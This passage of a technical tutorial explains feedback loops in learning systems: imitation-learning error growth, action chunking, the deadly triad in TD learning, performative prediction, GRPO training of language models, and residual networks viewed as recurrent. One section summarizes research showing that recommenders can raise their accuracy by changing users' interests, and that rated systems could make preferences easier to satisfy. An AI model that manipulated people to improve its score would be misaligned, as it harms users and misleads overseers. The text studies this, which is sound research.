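The comparison depends on several assumptions. The expert must be available during training and able to choose actions in states it would never have entered. The loss function must be strongly convex, which the loss of a deep network generally is not. The number of training rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. Also, $\varepsilon$ now measures the error of the best policy on all the collected states, which may be harder to fit than the expert's own, so it need not be 0.01.

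Most importantly, mistakes must be recoverable. An expert who uses $u_t = -0.6x_t$ in the earlier example halves any displacement at each step, so a displacement of 0.01 adds at most 0.02 to the sum of all later errors. If a mistake sends a car off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's bound is no better than behavior cloning's.

### What recent work changes

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2024 proof by Foster and colleagues that behavior cloning need not get worse as runs get longer. The proof applies if the learner's set of possible policies includes the expert, training maximizes the probability of the expert's recorded actions, and the total reward of a run has a fixed limit. The reward for a math problem with one right answer has such a limit, however long the solution. The older bound still holds for a fixed error per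 step. But longer demonstrations contain more examples, so the error per step falls with length, and the chance of going wrong somewhere in a run can stay the same.

Sriraman and colleagues then show that this favorable result depends on a noise-free expert. They assume that at each step the expert's action comes from a noise source with probability $\eta$, and that the learner should match the expert without the noise. For a task of $T$ steps, the number of demonstrations that behavior cloning needs then grows roughly like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$. With 20% noise and 50 steps, that factor is about 70,000. If the learner can instead ask the noisy expert about the states it visits itself, the number of training rounds grows only roughly like $T^2$. They tested this on language models, whose states are the texts they have written so far. With a noisy expert, their interactive method was much better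 than behavior cloning at adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and at school math problems. With a noise-free expert, the two methods were about equally good.

Robots raise a different problem, because their actions are continuous quantities such as forces or positions. A clone practically never outputs exactly the expert's number, so counting disagreements gives $\varepsilon = 1$ and the bound is useless. Measuring the size of the error doesn't solve this. Suppose the expert in our one-number system uses $u = -0.6x$, and its demonstrations contain only states between −0.01 and 0.01. Two clones both stay within 0.0055 of the expert's actions on all of them:

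| Clone's rule | Resulting loop | State after 50 steps, starting at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $u = -0.6x + 0.0055$ | $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 0.0055$ | 0.011 |
| $u = -0.05x$ | $x_{t+1} = 1.05x_t$ | 0.115, and still growing |

The demonstrations hardly distinguish these rules, but only one of them gives a stable loop. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such failures can happen even if the environment would settle by itself. They constructed pairs of environments in which the expert's rule for each destabilizes the other. The demonstrations don't reveal which environment the learner is in, and doing nothing would be safe in both but would not copy the expert. The worst-case error of any smooth, deterministic clone therefore grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the environment is unstable by itself,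 no algorithm that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid this exponential growth.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyzed two remedies. One is to add random noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the demonstrations include recoveries. If the noise pushes our state to 0.5, the clone's action $-0.05x$ differs from the expert's by 0.275, an error that training can detect and correct. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't require querying the expert repeatedly. On a simulated running robot, it worked about as well, given enough noise, as methods that do.

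The other remedy is action chunking, which modern robots use widely. The policy predicts several actions at once and executes them without new observations, so each chunk is a short stretch of open-loop control. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent exponential error growth if the environment is stable by itself, because a flawed policy then intervenes less often. In our unstable example, by contrast, a chunk of ten steps would multiply any error by 2.6 before the next correction. Many robots meet this stability condition because a fast low-level controller holds them near the policy's target position. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) reports that stiff, weakly damped controllers amplify a cloned policy's errors most, so ranking controller settings only by the policy's error on held-out demonstrations can give the wrong order.

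Two experimental studies from August 2026 found that stability doesn't fully explain why chunking helps. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on human demonstrations of 90 simulated tasks. Actions were easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier, which suggests that people act on what they saw a moment ago. A policy that chose a new action at every step from an old observation did as well as chunking or better. Delay made the loop unstable in the one-number example, but these robots tolerate it much better.

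Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, attribute most of the benefit to the policy's lack of memory. Human demonstrators use information that the current camera image doesn't show, such as how long they have waited. If a demonstrator pauses for five steps before lifting an object, the image is the same throughout the pause, so a policy that sees only the latest image or two cannot tell when to lift. A chunk can contain the whole pause and the lift. With demonstrations that depended only on the current state, the policies generally did best when they looked again after every action. The same was true with human-like demonstrations when the policies had a long enough history of images.

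### When the policy needs its own memory

The environment can store state for a policy only if the policy can observe that state. If the current observation leaves out something relevant, the environment is partially observed, and the best action may depend on the history $o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t$ of observations and actions.

Recht's pushing task turns into an example if we hide the velocity. The position $p$ and velocity $v$ follow

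$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t$$

and the object should come to rest at 0. With both numbers visible, the rule $u_t = -p_t - 2v_t$ achieves this in two steps. An object at rest at −1 gets a push of +1, which makes it move at speed 1. It is still at −1 after that step, so the rule now gives a push of −1, and the object arrives at 0 and stops there.

A policy that sees only the position observes −1 both times, but the right action is +1 the first time and −1 the second. No rule based on the current position can give both. If the policy uses $u_t = -kp_t$ with any positive $k$, the eigenvalues have magnitude $\sqrt{1+k}$, which is always above 1. The object then swings past the target with growing speed, and for $k = 0.1$ the oscillation grows by about 5% per step.

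Remembering one earlier position and one earlier action solves the problem, because they reveal the velocity:

$$v_t = (p_t - p_{t-1}) + u_{t-1}$$

The policy can get these numbers from a fixed window of recent observations and actions, which a feedforward network can take as input. If it isn't clear in advance how far back the relevant information lies, a recurrent memory is the natural choice. The agent then has two feedback loops, because its own state and the environment's state both carry information to the next step.

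The recurrent part of an agent may need little training. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) left the recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the layers around them. This worked about as well as training everything on most of their tasks, and some tasks required recall over hundreds of steps. In one agent, leaving the recurrent weights untrained reduced the number of trained parameters from 1.12 million to 0.33 million.

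An untrained memory can work because its state can show when an input arrived. Suppose one unit multiplies its state by 0.9 at each step and another by 0.5, and both add the new input. An input of 1 leaves the values (1, 1) when it arrives and about (0.59, 0.03) five steps later, so the trained layers can use these values to determine when the input arrived. But Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with frozen memories failed at tasks that required counting.

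It is less clear whether transformers are better memories for reinforcement learning than recurrent networks. A transformer can look back at every stored observation, which should make recall easy. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026), Ni and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers remember well but fail to assign credit, so they don't learn which earlier action led to a later reward. Wang and colleagues did not test transformers again. They chose two recurrent designs as baselines because earlier comparisons had ranked them highest.

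Zeng and colleagues got good results from long histories with imitation learning, where the training data contain the right action for every step and the learner never has to work out which action earned a reward. These results therefore provide little evidence about how well a policy would learn to use the same history from rewards alone.

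## Feedback through learning

In supervised learning on a fixed dataset, updating the network does not change the examples or their targets. In reinforcement learning, an update often changes both, and so affects what the next update learns from. Many algorithms use bootstrapping, training an estimate toward a target that contains the same estimate. The current policy also determines which data the agent collects next.

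### Value iteration as a loop and as a network

The value of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from there on. Later rewards usually count less: a reward $n$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^n$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If the rules of the environment are known, value iteration finds the best achievable values by repeating one update for all states:

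$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big]$$

$R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. The Bellman operator is the function that turns the list $V_k$ into $V_{k+1}$.

In a corridor of three cells with a goal just past the right end, entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The values of the three cells start at zero. After successive sweeps they are (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.9, 1) and (0.81, 0.9, 1), with the effect of the reward reaching one more cell each time. A fourth sweep changes nothing, so the values have reached a fixed point.

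The operator is a contraction. When it is applied to two lists of values, averaging over next states and picking the best action cannot increase the largest difference between them in any state, and the discount multiplies that difference by $\gamma$. After $k$ sweeps the error is therefore at most $\gamma^k$ times its initial value. Reducing it to 1% of that value takes up to 44 sweeps with $\gamma = 0.9$ and up to about 460 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

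Running $k$ sweeps is equivalent to passing through a stack of $k$ layers with tied weights. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) builds such a stack into a policy for finding routes on grid maps. The network first turns the map into an image of rewards, high at the goal and low near obstacles. A convolutional layer then computes the value of each action in each cell, using one small filter per action in place of the transition probabilities. Taking the maximum over actions gives the new value map. The network repeats these two operations $K$ times with the same filters, and it receives the reward image again each time, as a recurrent network receives its input. Tamar and colleagues chose $K$ in proportion to the size of the map, so that information from the goal could reach every cell.

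*Value Iteration Networks* (2016) trained a network by backpropagation to copy optimal routes on random maps. The network generalized better to new maps than ordinary convolutional networks, which have no planning step. Its planning layers are certainly an unrolled loop, because the design ties their weights. But training can produce filters that are not discounted probabilities, so the learned step need not be a contraction. The filters are also the same everywhere on the map, as *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out. The planner can therefore represent a wall only as a place with a low reward, not as a place where a move fails.

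### When the target moves with the estimate

An agent that doesn't know $P$ and $R$ has to learn from the transitions it experiences. After moving from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, temporal-difference (TD) learning shifts the value of $s$ toward the reward plus the discounted value of $s'$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

This update is bootstrapped because $V$ appears in its own target. It works reliably when a table holds a separate value for every state. Large problems have too many states for a table, so the agent uses a function with fewer weights than there are states. Adjusting the weights to correct one state's value then also changes the values of other states, possibly including the state that supplied the target.

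*Feature-Based Methods* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives a two-state example of how badly this can go. State A always leads to state B, and all rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. The agent estimates the value of A as $w$ and the value of B as $2w$, where $w$ is its only weight. Both estimates are correct at $w = 0$.

Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, analyze what happens if the agent updates only on the transition from A to B. The target for A is $\gamma \cdot 2w$, so the error is $(2\gamma - 1)w$ and the update is

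$$w \leftarrow \big(1 + \eta(2\gamma - 1)\big)\,w$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.08. If $w$ starts at 10, the value of A is 10 and its target is 18. The update raises $w$ to 10.8, but it also raises the target to 19.44, so the error grows from 8 to 8.64. After 100 updates, $w$ is about 2,200 times its starting value. The correct answer, $w = 0$, is an unstable fixed point of the update, like the fixed point of $2h - 2$. A smaller learning rate only slows the growth.

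Updating B as well can restore stability if B is updated often enough. If the episode ends after B, the target for B is 0 and each update to B multiplies $w$ by $1 - 4\eta = 0.6$. One update for each state then multiplies $w$ by about 0.65, so the estimate converges. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's original version, B leads back to itself forever. Each update to B then multiplies $w$ by 0.96, and one update for each state gives a factor of 1.04, so $w$ grows. Their calculation, which gives both states equal weight in the fit at every step, diverges whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 5/6. But an agent that follows these transitions spends far more time in B than in A, and ten updates for B with one for A give a factor of 0.72, so $w$ shrinks.

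Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved a general version of this result. TD learning with a value estimate that is linear in its weights converges when the states in the training data occur as often as they do in the long run under the policy. It may diverge if they occur with other frequencies.

### The deadly triad

The agent in the example uses function approximation, bootstraps, and learns off-policy, which means that its data have a different distribution from the one the policy under evaluation would produce. Sutton and Barto named this combination the deadly triad in their 2018 textbook.

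Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the runaway growth in the example. With separate entries for A and B, the value of A moves toward 0.9 times the value of B and stays there, which may be wrong but is finite. Without bootstrapping, the target for A is the total reward that actually followed, which is 0, so each update multiplies $w$ by 0.9. On-policy data include enough updates for B to prevent the growth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the triad to explain two famous results. The backgammon program TD-Gammon succeeded using bootstrapping and a neural network, but it learned from its own play. Baird's six-state example of 1995 had all three ingredients, and its weights grew without bound.

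According to the same survey, any two of the ingredients are safe together. This holds for linear estimates, but neural networks add another source of instability. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) splits the condition for stability into two parts. The first concerns off-policy data and compares how much a change in the weights moves the target with how much it moves the estimate. A positive difference means instability, and in the two-state example the difference is $2\gamma - 1 = 0.8$. The second part concerns the curvature of the network and can cause instability even with on-policy data. It is zero for a linear estimate, which has no curvature.

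### Target networks and later remedies

The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play many Atari video games in the 2010s, combines all three ingredients of the triad. Its main protection is a target network, a copy of the network that supplies the targets and stays frozen between periodic updates. This delays the feedback but doesn't always remove it. In the two-state example with updates only for A, refreshing the target network every ten steps reduces the growth over those steps from a factor of 2.16 to 1.52. With very long periods between refreshes, $w$ settles at 1.8 times its previous value before each refresh, so it still diverges.

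If each period is long, the learner nearly finishes fitting one frozen set of targets before it gets the next. In *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) proves that in the linear case, when this slower loop of complete fits is stable, every sufficiently long period leads to the exact solution. In the example, the slower loop multiplies $w$ by 1.8, so it is unstable and the theorem does not apply. In the experiments of *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026), which used tables instead of networks, learning sometimes failed entirely with short periods, was fast but stopped improving with medium ones, and was slow but succeeded with long ones.

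How often does the triad cause trouble in practice? Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. The rewards lay between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if its estimates went beyond that limit. Plain Q-learning without a target network did so in 61% of runs, and the rate depended strongly on the settings:

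| Setting varied in plain Q-learning | Lower rate of soft divergence | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of real reward before bootstrapping | 21% (ten steps) | 94% (one step) |
| Choice of stored experience | 52% (uniform) | 77% (strong priority for large errors) |
| Size of the network | 53% (small) | 67% (larger) |

The first two rows fit the theory. Using ten real rewards before the estimate enters the target reduces the estimate's weight from 0.99 to about 0.90, and prioritizing large errors makes the data more off-policy. The third row contradicted van Hasselt and colleagues' prediction that bigger networks would behave more like tables. Double Q-learning, which uses a target network and also corrects a tendency to overestimate, diverged in only about 10% of runs.

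No run diverged without limit, but estimates often rose above a million before returning to plausible levels. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this in the two-state example by adding a second trainable number, which let $w$ grow at first and then recover. Agents with unrealistic value estimates tended to play worse, though some still ranked the actions well enough to score.

Other remedies change the update itself. Gradient-TD methods prevent the divergence that the triad can cause. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the earliest of these methods as slow and a corrected version as nearly as fast as ordinary TD. More recent work has tried to remove the target network. Gallici and colleagues proved that TD learning converges without one if the network uses layer normalization, which rescales the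 activations for each input, together with a penalty on large weights. In the two-state example, a penalty that pulls the weight toward zero with strength $\lambda$ changes the factor to $1 + \eta(2\gamma - 1 - \lambda)$, which is below 1 once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.8.

Their algorithm, PQN, converged on Baird's example, where versions without these changes failed. On Atari games, it was competitive with Rainbow, a more elaborate method, and ran up to 50 times faster than DQN. The proof assumes bounded weights and shrinking learning rates. It guarantees only that TD learning converges, and the values it converges to can still be poor estimates of the true ones. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) describes a similar change in another algorithm, CrossQ, which replaces the target network with batch normalization and learns from less experience.

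### When the policy chooses its own data

A learner can have correct targets and still fail because of the data it collects. Suppose one slot machine always pays 1, and another pays 10 with probability 0.3, for an average of 3. An agent tries each once and then always picks the one with the higher average so far. In 70% of cases the better machine pays nothing on the first try, so the agent never returns to it and its estimate for that machine stays at 0. The error on the data it keeps collecting is zero, so training never corrects the mistake. The same can happen to whole regions of an environment. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), bootstrapping with function approximation can leave training stuck in one part of the state space.

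The usual remedy is exploration, such as picking a random action some of the time. Van Hasselt and colleagues' agents did this for 1% of their choices. But the data then come from a partly random policy, while Q-learning estimates the values of the best policy. Exploration thus makes training more off-policy, and off-policy training is one of the three ingredients of the triad.

### Predictions that change the population

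Supervised learning has a similar loop when people react to a model's predictions and developers retrain it on the results. *Performative Prediction* (2020) analyzes this kind of retraining. For example, a news site might give articles more prominence when it expects them to get more clicks. Suppose an article gets 10 clicks from its own appeal, plus half a click for every click the model predicted. If each new prediction equals the last observed number, the predictions go 10, 15, 17.5 and approach 20. A prediction of 20 is correct, but 10 of those clicks come from the prominence it gave the article.

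This retraining loop is a contraction with factor 0.5. With a factor of 1.1, the predictions would grow without limit. In general, retraining converges to a unique stable point if the loss function is well-behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). Like DAgger's guarantee, this result requires a strongly convex loss.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that some part of the target, such as an article's own appeal, does not depend on the model. He proves that suitably regularized retraining then converges toward the direction of that part, however strong the model's influence. In the example with a factor of 1.1, suppose that a penalty divides every new prediction by 1.5. Articles with an appeal of 10 and 20 then settle at predictions of 25 and 50, which are 2.5 times too high but in the right ratio.

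A learner can also gain by changing its data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, note that a system that predicts clicks can improve its accuracy by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. They tested this in a simulated news service whose recommender was a small network that learned to predict clicks. Showing users an article raised their interest in similar articles, and users came back more often when the top article matched their interests.

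In half of the runs, Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains 20 recommenders in parallel and, every ten steps, replaces the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Ordinary gradient descent responds only to the error of the current prediction, while selection also favors recommenders whose earlier choices made their audience easier to predict. Over 20 trials, accuracy rose faster with selection, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, selection produced more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy.

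The simulation assumes that recommendations change users, and it usually ended with a single type of user. The experiment therefore does not estimate how strongly real services change their audiences. It isolates the effect of the training method, since both kinds of run had the same accuracy goal and random seeds. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the recommenders among copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the simulated news service.

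### Which loops remain when language models learn from rewards

When a language model trains by reinforcement learning, each token it writes is an action. Often the only reward comes at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer to a math problem. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) compares several algorithms for this setting. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a critic, a model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. Each token's credit is the actual reward minus the prediction. In this form the critic is only a baseline, and the target is the actual reward. Some versions of PPO also include the critic's later predictions in the target, which is bootstrapping.

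Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores response $i$ by its reward $r_i$ relative to the group:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If one of four responses is correct, it gets a score of about 1.73 and the others get −0.58. In the standard form, every token in a response receives the same score. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) describes the critic as a known source of instability and bias. Memory use is another reason to drop it, because PPO typically keeps four models loaded.

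GRPO thus removes the feedback loop through the targets but keeps the one through the data, because each update changes the responses that later updates learn from. As *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains, these responses come from a recent version of the model being trained. A ratio of probabilities corrects for the small difference between that version and the current one, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from a fixed reference model.

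Under this formula, exploration fails when all responses to a prompt are wrong, because each reward equals the mean, every score is 0, and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The model can therefore learn from a problem only if it already solves that problem some of the time.

Feedback also depends on where the reward comes from. The correct answer to a math problem doesn't depend on the model, so the reward rule stays fixed while the responses change. Ratings are less independent of the model. *Learning Without Critics?* mentions methods that replace human ratings with ratings generated by language models, which gives models' outputs another way to shape their training. Krueger and colleagues warn that, with human ratings, a system could improve its score by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

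### Learning within the activations

A recurrent agent can also learn without changing its weights. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained a recurrent network on many related tasks. At each step the network received the observation, its last action, the reward and a signal for the end of an episode. It kept its state between episodes of the same task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights slowly across tasks, while the state held what the agent had learned about the current task.

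Two slot machines are enough to show how this works. In each new task, one machine always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It gets ten pulls. The best strategy is to try one machine, stay if it pays, and switch if it doesn't. With the machines numbered 0 and 1, an agent can do this with one bit of state, $h$, the machine to pull next:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (1 - r_t)$$

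This is the XOR step from the parity network, now with the reward as its input. The agent earns 9.5 on average, because its first pull earns nothing half of the time. A policy with no memory of earlier rewards earns 5 on average. The weights that compute XOR are the same in every task, and only $h$ differs. An observer who saw only the agent's choices would conclude that it learns from reward.

Training produces such a rule because the goal is to maximize total reward over the whole task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in RL² the weights change only after several episodes of a task, so the agent does best if it explores early and uses the results later. No one has to program this exploration. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues developed the idea independently, and their *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) emphasizes that the learned algorithm can be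 quite different from the one that trained the network. Duan and colleagues found that on small problems their agent performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms with optimality guarantees. They also applied it to navigation from images.

The learned algorithm suits the tasks it was trained on and may fail elsewhere. If both machines paid only some of the time, the XOR rule would switch away from the better one whenever it didn't pay. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, offer an explanation for such limits. They treat the identity of the task as a hidden part of the environment, and their experiments suggest that the network's state acts as a belief about it. On this view, the agent's learning is a form of the memory a policy needs when it can't observe everything. A belief that covers only the training tasks can't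 represent a new kind of task.

Plain recurrent networks remain strong at meta-reinforcement learning. Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, compared them with more specialized methods and got the best results from recurrent agents with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. In such an agent, some weights that would otherwise be fixed can change with the recurrent state.

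## When a residual network equals an unrolled recurrent network

In the systems described so far, some output really does return as input. A residual network has no such connection, so the claim that it is recurrent needs an argument. Liao and Poggio give one in three steps:

1. Take a recurrent network that repeats $h_t = K(h_{t-1}) + h_{t-1}$ and receives its input only at the start. Unrolled, it is a residual network with tied weights.
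2. Residual networks with tied weights classify images almost as well as ordinary ones.
3. Ordinary residual networks therefore work well mainly because they approximate a recurrent computation that the task requires.

The first step is algebra. $K$ stands for a small group of nonlinear layers and $I$ for the identity, so $n$ repetitions starting from the input $x_0$ give

$$h_n = (K + I)^n(x_0)$$

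where the exponent means applying the step $n$ times. The same formula describes $n$ residual blocks that share one set of weights. It doesn't cover every recurrent network, because nothing enters after the start. The parity loop, which reads a new bit at every step, has a different form.

Ordinary residual networks have different weights in each block, so the first step doesn't apply to them. The claim about them rests on the third step, which Liao and Poggio call a conjecture. It doesn't follow from the other two steps, because a tied network's success shows only that repeating the same weights can solve the task. An untied network may solve it in another way. Liao and Poggio extend the conjecture to most deep feedforward networks.

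### A tied network that repeats one step

Suppose a network has to infer a hidden quantity $z$ from a measurement $x = 1.5z$. If $x = 3$, the answer is 2. The loop takes $x$ itself as its first guess and corrects each guess by 0.3 times the error in the measurement it predicts:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + 0.3\,(x - 1.5\,z_t)$$

The first guess of 3 gives a predicted measurement of 4.5, which is 1.5 too high, so the guess falls by 0.45 to 2.55. The next guesses are 2.30, 2.17 and 2.09. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 0.3 · 1.5 = 0.55, so the update is a contraction with its fixed point at 2.

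Every correction uses $x$, but Liao and Poggio's recurrence receives its input only once, so the state has to hold both $z$ and $x$. The block adds $0.3(x - 1.5z)$ to $z$ and 0 to $x$, and the shortcut carries $x$ forward unchanged. Unrolling this recurrence for four steps gives a residual network with four tied blocks and an output of 2.09.

Two other networks with four blocks do better, because they are exact for any $x$. In one, the first block subtracts a third of the input and the other three add nothing, so the state is 2 from the first block on. In the other, every block subtracts a twelfth of the input, and the state goes 3, 2.75, 2.5, 2.25, 2. This network has tied weights, but it doesn't correct errors. A fifth pass would take its state to 1.75, while a fifth pass of the inference loop would bring the loop's state closer to 2. These three computations are hard to tell apart from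 their outputs after four blocks.

### Tied and untied networks on photographs

Liao and Poggio tested the second step on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories, and on ImageNet. Image networks work in stages, each with its own image resolution. Liao and Poggio repeated one block within each stage and trained each design twice, once with tied weights and once with untied weights.

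| Network | Repetitions in each stage | Parameters, untied | Parameters, tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two stages | 9, 1 | 778,186 | 187,338 |
| CIFAR-10, three stages | 9, 9, 9 | 897,386 | 121,450 |
| ImageNet, four stages | 2, 3, 10, 3 | 29,094,888 | 8,370,024 |

The two-stage network was always more accurate with tied weights. Tying the later stages as well sometimes made a network slightly worse. Liao and Poggio claim similar performance with "orders of magnitude fewer parameters" in their abstract, but tying reduced the number of parameters here by a factor of 3.5 to 7.4. The factor grows with the number of repetitions, and they did not tie a network with hundreds of layers. They trained the ImageNet networks for only 12 passes through the data, which they considered enough for a comparison.

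They explain the gain in the first stage by supposing that their block resembles the recurrent computation in early visual areas. The gain could also arise because a model with fewer weights overfits less on a small dataset.

The tied networks benefit from repetition. When Liao and Poggio trained the two-stage network with 1, 10 or 30 repetitions in its first stage, the error fell as the number of repetitions rose, although all three versions had 187,338 parameters. They also trained a network with 10 repetitions and tested it with 4 to 20. It handled the change well, and slightly more than 10 may have helped a little. They caution that such a network is not guaranteed to converge if it keeps running.

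One detail complicates the equivalence. The networks use batch normalization, which subtracts a mean from each channel of the signal and divides by a standard deviation. With one set of these statistics for all repetitions, performance generally suffered. It recovered when Liao and Poggio computed separate statistics for each step. The update they actually ran is therefore

$$h_t = K_t(h_{t-1}) + h_{t-1}$$

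where every $K_t$ has the same weights but its own means and standard deviations. In the first stage of the two-stage network, that comes to 256 numbers per step, next to about 74,000 shared weights. The tied network is thus almost time-invariant, but not quite. Spoerer and colleagues made the same compromise in their recurrent classifier. Liao and Poggio's statistics come from the training images and not from gradient descent, which is presumably why their network could run for more steps than in training.

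### Any layered network can become a loop

The equivalence has a bigger problem, which is that it comes too cheaply. Take a residual network with 50 different blocks and let its state carry a counter $l$ along with $h$:

$$(h,\, l) \;\mapsto\; (h + F_l(h),\; l + 1)$$

A residual network with 50 blocks can be written as a single function that a loop applies 50 times. At each step, the function reads a counter and applies the matching block. The same construction makes every layered network of constant width recurrent, whatever its blocks compute.

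The counter needs no special machinery. Suppose the first layer adds 3 and the second doubles. Two markers, $m_1$ and $m_2$, start at 1 and 0 and show which layer's turn it is. The repeated step is

$$h' = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(h + 3 - 1000(1 - m_1)\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2h - 1000(1 - m_2)\big), \qquad (m_1', m_2') = (0, m_1)$$

Starting from 5, the first pass gives 8 + 0 = 8, because the doubling unit receives 10 − 1000 and outputs 0. The second pass gives 0 + 16 = 16. The step works for any state between 0 and 500, and a constant larger than 1000 extends the range.

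Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) prove this for transformers in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. They show that any transformer with $L$ layers, of which $R$ are distinct, can be rewritten as a single layer that runs $L$ times. This layer contains the neurons and attention heads of all $R$ layers side by side, and its state includes a depth counter. At each step, a large negative number turns off the neurons that don't belong to the current layer, as in the example. The attention heads that don't belong to it attend only to a dummy token whose value is zero, so they contribute nothing.

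Another construction needs no counter. In *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019), the state has a separate slot for each layer's output, and every pass recomputes all the slots at once. For three layers with slots $a$, $b$ and $c$, the step is

$$a' = f_1(x), \qquad b' = f_2(a), \qquad c' = f_3(b)$$

After one pass $a$ is correct, after two passes $b$ is too, and after three passes $c$ holds the output of the original network. A fourth pass changes nothing, so the loop has reached a fixed point. Each layer has its own slot in the state, so the layers can differ in width, and the state is as wide as all of them together. Any feedforward network can be written as a loop that reaches a fixed point, so reaching one is not by itself a sign of iterative computation either.

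In such a loop, a single weight matrix holds all the layers. *Pruning Increases Orderedness in Recurrent Computation* (2025) explains that for the loop to act as a layered network, the weights must form rectangular blocks on one side of the diagonal, so that signals never flow back to an earlier group of neurons. This expresses in matrix form van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's description of feedforward networks as recurrent networks without feedback.

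Two results from 2026 show that the loop itself needs to contain very little. *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* (2026) spreads one evaluation of an $L$-layer ReLU network over $L$ recurrent steps, using a marker in the starting state. The loop's matrix contains only the original weights, zeros and ones. In *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026), a looped transformer with fixed attention matrices exactly simulates every target transformer of a given size, including targets with different weights in every layer. Only the embedding of the input depends on the target, so the same loop can simulate any of these transformers, and the state holds all the differences between their layers.

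So calling a network equivalent to a recurrent one is nearly uninformative without a limit on the size of the loop. In Saunshi and colleagues' theorem, that size depends on $R$, the number of distinct layers. If 50 layers are all different, the looped layer needs 50 times as many attention heads and about 50 times as many neurons, and it runs all of them 50 times to do the work of 50 layers. If all the layers are the same, $R$ is 1 and the loop is about as small as one layer. Describing a residual network as recurrent is informative only when far fewer distinct blocks than layers can reproduce what the network does, at least approximately.

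Liao and Poggio's tied networks meet this standard. Their three-stage CIFAR-10 network uses 3 blocks for 27 repetitions, and their ImageNet network uses 4 for 18. For ordinary residual networks, the question is open until someone inspects trained ones, because their design doesn't make the blocks alike. Their weights also start out as independent random numbers, so any resemblance between trained blocks must come from training. *Lecture notes* (2026) on the statistics of random networks explains that sharing weights correlates the activity of different layers, whereas in an untied network the probability distribution splits into one factor per layer.

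Liao and Poggio offer one indirect hint that the blocks of a trained residual network perform similar refinements. Other researchers had found that replacing random blocks with the identity during training doesn't hurt the network. If the blocks are similar, losing a few should do little damage. But a network whose blocks refine the representation in different ways might tolerate the loss just as well. A direct test has to compare the blocks of a trained network.

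### Changes of size, and the link to the LSTM

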